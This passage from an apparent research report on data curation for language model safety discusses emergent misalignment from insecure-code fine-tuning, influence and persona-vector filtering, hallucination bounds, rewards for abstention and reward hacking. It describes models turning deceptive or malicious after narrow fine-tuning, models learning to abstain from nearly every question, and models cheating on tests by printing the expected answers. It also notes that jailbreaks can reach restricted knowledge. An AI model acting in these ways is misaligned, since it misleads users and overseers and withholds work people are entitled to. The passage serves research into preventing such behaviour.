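A model can also learn behaviour from a document that the document does not contain. In emergent misalignment, for example, bad examples on one subject lead to misbehaviour on others. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts the original 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to write insecure code for users who had not asked for it. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in matters unrelated to code. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as teaching material. The same program can thus be harmful or harmless as training data, depending on the request that precedes it.

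A model can pick up unintended traits even from harmless data that no safety filter would flag. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a later experiment in which a model learned to give 19th-century names for birds and began to act as if it lived in the 19th century.

These results come from fine-tuning, and viewing a model as a mixture of writers suggests that they carry over poorly to pretraining. Fine-tuning only on insecure code makes the model more likely to write like a careless or malicious person in every conversation. In a large pretraining corpus, the same code is mixed with far more text by other people, so the model can learn that some programmers write such code.

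In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on equal parts sound and insecure code. An automatic judge rated the model about 1 out of 100 for evil. Training on only the most harmful examples raised the score about tenfold.

Pretraining still affects how the misbehaviour spreads. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that it spreads unevenly across questions. The activations that a question produced in the pretrained model predicted how badly the model would answer it after narrow fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits form early in pretraining and still steer the finished assistant. Curation might therefore change these directions, though changing the text about AI did not make models consistently more resistant to the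 misbehaviour.

### Selecting data by its effect

If content is an unreliable guide, a curator can instead estimate what each example does to the model. An influence function estimates how a behaviour would change if one training example $z$ counted slightly more:

$$I(z) = -\nabla\phi(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z,\theta)$$

Here $\phi$ measures the unwanted behaviour, $\ell$ is the loss on the example, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The factor $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell$ estimates how the parameters would shift, and $\nabla\phi$ converts that shift into a change in behaviour. The curator removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains.

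A cheaper method uses persona vectors, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector $v$ is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as evil or flattery. For a training example with prompt $x$ and answer $y$, the score is

$$v\cdot\big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big]$$

where $a$ stands for the activations and $y'$ is the model's own answer before training. A high score means that the example would pull the model further towards the trait. A still cheaper version, the vector filter, leaves out the second term. Kowal and colleagues compared these methods with their own, concept influence, which calculates an example's influence on a trait direction instead of on particular test answers.

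| Method | What it requires | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | One pass through the model | 57 |
| Persona vector with comparison | The same, plus the model's own answers | 142 |
| Influence function | Gradients and an estimate of $H$ | 1,161 |
| Concept influence | Gradients, an estimate of $H$ and a trait direction | 1,170 |

The times exclude estimating and inverting $H$, which itself takes a lot of computation. Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four fine-tuning datasets, each half harmless and half bad. Removing the highest-scoring examples generally made the retrained models much less evil, and concept influence worked best. The vector filter did well when the bad examples resembled the test, as with harmful opinions, but sometimes failed entirely when the bad examples were mistakes in school mathematics.

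The vector filter did better on real conversations. Fine-tuning a base model on a public collection of conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning it on only the 5 per cent of conversations that the filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8.

Classifiers that judge content remain competitive. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) uses WildGuard, a classifier of harmful requests and answers, as a strong baseline. WildGuard marks the bad-advice examples as unsafe, but its confidence in each verdict is still a good indication of which are worst. But in one setting of the *DATE-LM* (2025) benchmark, removing the 30 examples that a gradient-based method ranked highest made retrained models safer than removing WildGuard's top 30 did.

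Long documents are another difficulty. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) notes that when a method adds up influence over every token in a long answer, a few harmful tokens are obscured by the harmless ones. The problem may be worse for web pages, which can be much longer than chat replies.

### The cost for a whole corpus

These tests all used fine-tuning data, so any figure for the computation needed to filter a pretraining corpus is a rough estimate. Reading a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. Running a vector filter over the corpus with a model as large as the one being trained would therefore add about a third to the training computation. A scoring model a tenth of that size would add about 3 per cent, compared with 0.83 per cent for the filter that used the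 most computation in *Deep Ignorance*.

Influence functions need a gradient for every document, which takes at least as much compute as pretraining. If the twentyfold gap in the table also held for a whole corpus, they would take about seven times as much as pretraining. They also need a trained model to score documents, so the developer would have to pretrain a second time on the selected data. Persona vectors may avoid the second run if an early checkpoint supplies usable directions. But web pages aren't divided into prompts and answers, so the version that compares two answers would need adapting.

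A developer could spend less on scoring by running a cheap classifier first or by scoring everything with a small model. A small model might work for insecure code or bad advice, which many models process in similar ways. It would detect subliminal signals poorly, because the number lists that affect one model most strongly may hardly affect another. For subliminal signals, recording which model wrote each synthetic document is cheaper and probably more reliable than scoring the text.

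Every method in the table also requires the curator to name a trait or supply examples of the behaviour to avoid. A curator who did not expect old bird names to change the date a model assumes would have had no reason to look for those names.

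## Requirements that depend on the model's knowledge, the user or later training

A curator can search a corpus for a trait such as flattery, but no document contains the right answer for requirements that depend on the model, its user or its later training. Whether a model should give someone's birthday or admit that it doesn't know depends on whether it has learned that birthday. Whether it should answer a question about viruses may depend on who is asking. The right next step in a long task depends on the mistakes the model has already made. Whether the model cheats at programming depends partly on what later training rewards.

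### Admitting ignorance

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

Removing false statements from the training text cannot prevent all hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model should be expected to make errors even when every statement in its corpus is true. An idealised learner that reproduced its data exactly would make none, but it would need an unlimited corpus. A model trained on finite text gives some probability to statements it has never seen, and it often cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones.

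The proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible but false ones. The corpus distribution $p$ gives all its probability to $\mathcal{V}$, and the model's distribution is $\hat p$. Now set the model a test. Half the time it sees a valid statement drawn from $p$, and half the time a false one picked at random from $\mathcal{E}$. It counts as judging a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Write $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ for its error rate on this "is it valid" test, and $\mathrm{err} = \hat p(\mathcal{E})$ for the share of its own output that is false. Then

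$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total that the corpus gives them.

The argument treats statements above and below the threshold separately. A false statement above it adds $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ to the test error, but the model generates it with a probability of more than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, at least twice as much. Below the threshold, the model wrongly rejects valid statements. If their total probability in the corpus is $b$, they add $b/2$ to the test error. The model gives all statements below the threshold a total probability of at least $b-\delta$. Valid statements can account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that, since each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so false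 statements must account for the rest. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. If the model gave the statements above the threshold too much total probability, scaling their probabilities down slightly would lower the loss, so training pushes the total towards the statements' real frequency. A model whose probabilities match real frequencies is called calibrated, and $\delta$ measures one weak form of mismatch. In measurements on GPT-4, the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but the model was less so after reinforcement learning.

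### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays illustrate the bound because they follow no pattern and each person has 364 wrong dates. Suppose that a fifth of the birthday statements in a corpus concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. If one statement is removed at random, there is a one-in-five chance that the remaining corpus doesn't contain that person's birthday. The share of statements whose fact appears only once therefore estimates how often new text will concern a fact missing from the training data, an idea that Kalai and colleagues trace to Alan Turing.

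Let $N$ be the number of training examples and $\mathrm{sr}$ the share of them that contain a fact seen only once. With at least 99 per cent probability, any training method produces a model with

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{K} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

where $K$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. With 100 million birthday statements and $\mathrm{sr} = 0.2$, the second term is 0.0055 and the third is about 0.0146. At least 18 per cent of a perfectly calibrated model's answers would be wrong. Kalai and colleagues round this to 20 per cent. With only 10,000 statements, the third term would be 0.9 and the bound would be useless. The same theorem describes a calibrated method whose error rate is at most about 20 per cent in the first case, so the bound is nearly as high as it could be.

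The theorem assumes that each correct answer is random and unrelated to the others, that it can be written in only one way, and that each question is as common in the test as in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the data are false or facts have several wordings. But few facts are as arbitrary as birthdays. A model that has never seen someone's nationality can often guess it from their name, and the theorem doesn't apply there.

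It also leaves some well-known hallucinations unexplained. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in the 2026 version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, that book and article titles usually appear many times online, yet models often invent references. They suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", a task that needs no obscure knowledge. A related model that reasons in writing counted them correctly by spelling the word out, so the fault lay in the model rather than in missing data.

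A model can avoid all these errors by always saying "I don't know", or by looking up a fixed list of questions and declining the rest. Such a model would be badly calibrated, which is why Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether giving up calibration is enough to avoid hallucination. They used the simpler, prompt-free setting of Kalai and Santosh Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They proved that a model which gives probability to statements outside its training data will, with high probability, hallucinate whether or not it is calibrated. One of the earlier bounds became uninformative for a very large corpus, leaving open the possibility that enough text would solve the problem, but Das and Srivastava's bound doesn't weaken in this way.

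The result depends on the strong assumption that every statement missing from the corpus is equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but false for sums, because a model that has learned to add can correctly add numbers it has never seen together.

### Adding "I don't know" to the corpus

The 2026 paper argues that adding documents in which people admit ignorance would not prevent most hallucinations, even if the corpus had no errors. Its theorem covers corpora that contain both dates and "I don't know" as answers to the same question. A calibrated model reproduces that mixture, so it gives a date for an unfamiliar name about as often as the corpus does for obscure people, and the date is usually wrong.

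The curator could go further and replace every date that appears once with an admission of ignorance. In the theorem this reduces $\mathrm{sr}$ to zero, but it also removes facts the model might have learned. The curator must also predict what the model will fail to learn. A large model may remember a birthday from a single obituary when a small one trained on the same corpus does not. "I don't know her birthday" would then be false if the large model said it, though true for the small one, so no label on the document can be right for both.

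Reweighting can also reduce hallucination by making the model less calibrated. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) fine-tuned small language models on 10,000 invented biographies. In one experiment, about 28 per cent of the facts in the training set appeared only once. They trained T5-small normally for two-thirds of the run, then repeated a random 5 per cent of the examples ten times each. The share of false statements in the model's free writing fell by about 40 per cent.

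The gain depended on the type of model. In two versions of GPT-2, which has the same general design as today's chat models, late repetition increased hallucination. Early repetition reduced it by only 8 to 10 per cent, and repeating at both stages had no effect. The experiments also covered only fine-tuning, so they don't show what the same weights would do in pretraining.

Miao and Kearns think that repetition makes the model overconfident about the repeated facts, so it writes about them more often and about things it barely knows less often. This helps when the model chooses its own subject. It doesn't teach the model to decline questions about people it knows nothing about, and accuracy on direct questions stopped improving after the repetition began. They also warn that the model may bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong.

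### Scores that reward guessing

Post-training can use what the finished model knows, because the developer can ask it questions and check the answers, but the developer still has to choose how to score them. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, guessing is always at least as good as admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025. Nine scored answers as either right or wrong, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for "I don't know".

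They suggest charging for errors and stating the charge in the question. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. A model that is right with probability $q$ can then expect

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $q$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and answering pays only if the model is more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

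The 2026 paper tested this on four commercial models from late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. It also tested a simple remedy for hallucination, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. The first pair of columns shows ordinary accuracy. The second pair shows the average score when the prompt stated that the score took errors into account, at a setting equivalent to losing one point per error.

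| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with remedy | Score with penalty | Score with penalty and remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The remedy raised every model's score when errors were penalised, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a company that competes on accuracy has a reason not to use it. Stating the scoring rule also changed behaviour without any training. Under the same scoring, GPT-5 got 0.18 when it knew about the penalty and 0.05 when it did not. But all four models remained overconfident. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, each scored lower without the remedy than a model that never answered.

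A prompt can therefore specify how cautious a model should be. No corpus can fix this in advance, because it depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A wrong guess about an acronym, for example, does less harm than one about a lift's weight limit. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model also has to judge the stakes.

Scoring can also affect data curation, because developers choose data partly by how well the resulting models do on benchmarks. If those benchmarks reward guessing, a developer comparing two corpora may prefer the one whose model guesses more often.

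### Training a model to abstain

Developers can use the same scores as rewards. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a common version that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-\lambda$ for an error. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability $q$ of being correct is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The paper's own method trains a model to follow a stated confidence target, and the paper reports competitive calibration with little loss of general ability. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can significantly reduce wrong answers without severely lowering performance, particularly in larger models.

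Even a well-designed reward can train a model to abstain too much. Many reinforcement learning methods have the model attempt each question several times and compare each attempt's reward with the average for that question. Early in training, the attempts at a hard question may be a mix of wrong answers and abstentions, with no correct answers. Abstaining then earns more than the average, so training encourages it. *KARL* (2026) reports that with fixed rewards this can lead a model to abstain too much early on and never recover. Once every attempt at a question is an abstention, all the rewards are the same and the comparison provides no training signal.

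*Abstention as an Action* (2026) derives this collapse mathematically and calls it a caveat to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues. It notes that several other teams had run into the same collapse as an engineering problem. During training, a developer therefore has to track how often the model abstains as well as how often it is wrong.

Curation can meet part of this requirement. Repeating important facts in the training data reduces the number that a model half knows, and including documents whose writers admit ignorance teaches it how to do so. Post-training has to match the model's admissions of ignorance to what it actually knows.

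### Answering one user and refusing another

A hospital may want a model to explain how a toxin works, while the model's developer may not want strangers to get the same explanation. Suppose the hospital and a stranger send exactly the same prompt, and the model has no other information about who is asking. The model has one probability distribution over answers to that prompt, so if the stranger may get the explanation at most once in a thousand attempts, the hospital can't get it more often than that.

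Filtering makes this limit permanent. After Rathi and Radford filtered out medical tokens, their models' answers to everyday health questions were about a quarter as coherent and relevant as the unfiltered model's, regardless of who asked.

The developer could put the user's status into the text, for example with a label that marks trusted users, and train the model to answer accordingly. But the model would respond to the label no matter who the user was, so checks outside the model would have to confirm the user's identity and stop others from adding the label.

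Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are a commercial example of this division. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable is available to anyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes.

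The arrangement began in June with version 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead of Fable when a question touched on certain topics. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, and the company admitted that its safeguards were tuned cautiously and would sometimes catch harmless requests. Anthropic at first released Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

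Two months later, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce these false alarms, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Anthropic still blocked work with both beneficial and dangerous uses in fields such as virology and toxicology. A company that had filtered the same biology out of its training data could not have corrected the mistake so quickly, because restoring the knowledge would have required more training.

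The drawback of this flexibility is that Fable's parameters contain everything Mythos knows. Anyone who gets past the safeguards with a jailbreak can access that knowledge, and so can anyone who steals the parameters. Developers who publish their model's parameters can't use this method.

### A separate model or a removable part

Data curation could meet the requirement if the developer trained more than one model. The public would get a model pretrained on filtered text, and verified users would get one pretrained on unfiltered text. Each subject that needs separate permission doubles the number of models, so separate access to biology and cybersecurity would take four. Pretraining four large models would be much more expensive than adding a run-time check.

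A cheaper plan is to pretrain one filtered model and then train a copy of it on the missing subject. The experiments on filtered protein models suggest that this could be affordable. But the extra training would then also be affordable for an outsider who had the filtered model's parameters and suitable data.

Gradient routing aims to produce both versions in one training run. Cloud and colleagues proposed it in 2024. In ordinary training, each document can adjust any of the network's parameters. With gradient routing, the developer decides which parameters a document may change. In a simple version, the parameters are divided into a shared part $\theta_s$ and a removable part $\theta_r$, and a labelled document $z$ on a restricted subject changes only the removable part:

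$$\Delta\theta_s = 0, \qquad \Delta\theta_r = -\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_r}\,\ell(z;\theta_s,\theta_r)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the training step and $\ell$ the loss. Other documents train the shared part. Verified users then get the whole network and everyone else gets it without $\theta_r$.

Like filtering, the method needs a classifier to label documents, but it may be less sensitive to the classifier's mistakes. Rathi and Radford describe the hope that a network can learn from weak labels which text belongs together. If the classifier misses a document about toxins but the removable part can already predict most of it, the shared part has little loss left to reduce and should learn little from the document. With filtering, a missed document trains the whole model.

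Shilov and colleagues developed the approach further in 2025. Sundara Rajan and colleagues built an image generator with a removable section. It drew restricted concepts somewhat more often than a generator trained on filtered images, but followed harmless prompts better. This compromise is useful for a developer who wants to keep the harmless knowledge in mixed documents. However, the published part can still relearn the restricted knowledge, and the approach requires changing how the network learns as well as choosing the data.

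None of these methods can verify that an applicant works at a hospital. Curation can produce a model that is safe to give to strangers, but developers need identity checks to decide who can use a model that is unsafe for general release.

### Acting well after its own mistakes

During pretraining, a model predicts each token from text that people wrote, but when it runs, it continues text that it partly wrote itself. For example, people who write guides to moving files between computers seldom explain what to do after deleting the wrong folder. A model working as an agent may delete the wrong folder at step 12 and then have to choose step 13 in a situation that its training text hardly covers.

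Researchers studied this problem in imitation learning, which trains a system such as a driving program to copy an expert's choices. Ross and Bagnell analysed it in 2010. Suppose that a task has $T$ steps, each bad step costs at most 1, and the learner chooses differently from the expert with probability at most $\varepsilon$ in situations that the expert reaches. If $J$ is the expected total cost, $\hat\pi$ the learner's way of acting and $\pi^*$ the expert's, then

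$$J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The square comes from mistakes that lead to further mistakes. The chance that the learner first departs from the expert at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon$. After that it may be somewhere the expert never went, where its training gives no assurance, and in the worst case it does badly on all the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. Adding up the possibilities gives

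$$\varepsilon\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le T^2\varepsilon$$

The table shows the expected number of bad steps for two learners that depart from the expert once in a thousand steps, one that recovers at once and one that never recovers.

| Length of task | Recovers at once | Never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 100 steps | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 steps | 1 | 368 |

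More text from experts can lower $\varepsilon$, but it doesn't show the learner how to recover from mistakes. In 2011 Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a procedure called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner attempts the task, and the expert labels the situations the learner reached with what it should have done. The developer adds these labels to the dataset, trains again and repeats the process, so the dataset also covers the learner's own mistakes.

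Let $\varepsilon'$ be the rate of wrong choices in situations that the learner reaches, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong choice can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The expected extra cost is then at most $uT\varepsilon'$. If an expert can undo any mistake within two or three steps, $u$ is small and this bound grows in proportion to the task length $T$. If the mistake is permanent, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a folder, $u$ can be nearly as large as $T$, and the bound can again grow with $T^2$.

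The bound describes a worst case, and language models are often far from it. Their training text includes bug reports, corrected proofs and forum threads in which someone tries several wrong fixes before finding the right one. Many tasks also reveal mistakes. Anthropic reports that its November models took 30 hours to write the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. The checker rejects faulty steps, so the models can fix each one before continuing, and without this they would have no realistic chance of completing such a long proof.

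A task without a checker is riskier. An agent that invents the name of a supplier may later write to that supplier, record a price and base a budget on it. An agent that admits at the start that it doesn't know the name avoids these errors. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, argue that misjudged confidence matters most for agents, because one bad decision can affect later actions and the outcome of the whole task.

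A curator can help by keeping records of failed attempts that a quality filter might discard, or by adding transcripts in which an assistant notices and corrects an error. Adding such transcripts is curation in the wide sense. These transcripts should help most with errors that people or earlier models also make.

A developer can't know a new model's errors until the model exists. The developer could then collect them, have an expert write the correct next steps and use the result in midtraining, but this is the same procedure as DAgger. It has to follow pretraining, and the errors change each time the model does. Reinforcement learning avoids the delay because the model trains on situations it has just produced. Run-time measures, such as backups and approval for irreversible actions, reduce $u$.

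### Not gaming a reward met later

Reinforcement learning can also create a problem that was rare in the corpus. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever its program passes a set of tests. The model can write a program that solves the task, or one that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. Researchers call the second approach reward hacking, and the requirement is that the model should not use it even though it earns the reward.

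Accuracy scoring is a mild example, because a model trained on it gets a higher score by guessing than by being honest about what it knows. Rewards for abstaining can cause the opposite problem, where the model declines to answer nearly everything. In both cases the model learns the behaviour that is rewarded, regardless of what its training documents recommend.

The earlier formula for reward training shows how much protection a curated corpus can give. An ideal learner multiplies the base model's probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the base model. If a programming task has faulty tests that no honest program can pass, and cheating earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0, training multiplies the odds of cheating by $e^{1/\beta}$.

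Suppose the base model trained on ordinary text would cheat in 1 per cent of attempts, and careful curation lowers this to 0.001 per cent.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Cheating after training, ordinary corpus | Cheating after training, curated corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.15% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 18% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When the penalty is strong, curation can determine whether a model usually cheats or hardly ever does, but when the penalty is weak, the model ends up cheating almost every time with or without curation. An increase of only $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9, in $r/\beta$ cancels a thousandfold reduction in the base model's tendency to cheat. Developers can't simply keep the penalty strong, because it also limits how much the model improves at honest work.

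The formula leaves out the fact that, in real training, a model can't be rewarded for cheating until it cheats. The ordinary model would cheat in about one in 100 attempts and the curated one in about one in 100,000, so curation may delay the habit or, in a short run, prevent it. But a long run may include millions of attempts, enough for even the curated model to cheat, and once cheating is rewarded, training makes it more likely.

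Removing all descriptions of cheating is unlikely to work either. A model that can write programs and read tests already has the skills to cheat, and could discover how while trying to pass. The descriptions are also useful, since a model that reviews code should recognise a program that only prints the expected answers.

Adding text about good behaviour may not help for long either, because later training can undo its effect, as in the experiment by Baines and colleagues. The most direct remedy is to change the reward. A developer can hide some of the tests, remove tasks that can't be passed without cheating, or give credit for reporting that the tests are faulty. This last change carries a similar risk to rewarding a model for saying "I don't know", because the model might learn to report faulty tests whenever a problem is hard. The developer would have to check a sample of these reports.

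Learning a single loophole could also harm a model's behaviour outside programming, as training on insecure code did. That harm depended on how the request presented the code, and the effect of learning a loophole may likewise depend on whether the surrounding text treats using it as a betrayal or as permitted. O'Brien and colleagues tried using midtraining to limit the spread of bad habits, with mixed results across model sizes.

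Curation can therefore make cheating rarer at the start of reinforcement learning and possibly less harmful if it begins. Whether cheating becomes a habit depends mainly on the rewards, which the developer can still correct during training, and on whether anyone reads enough of the model's successful attempts to notice the cheating.
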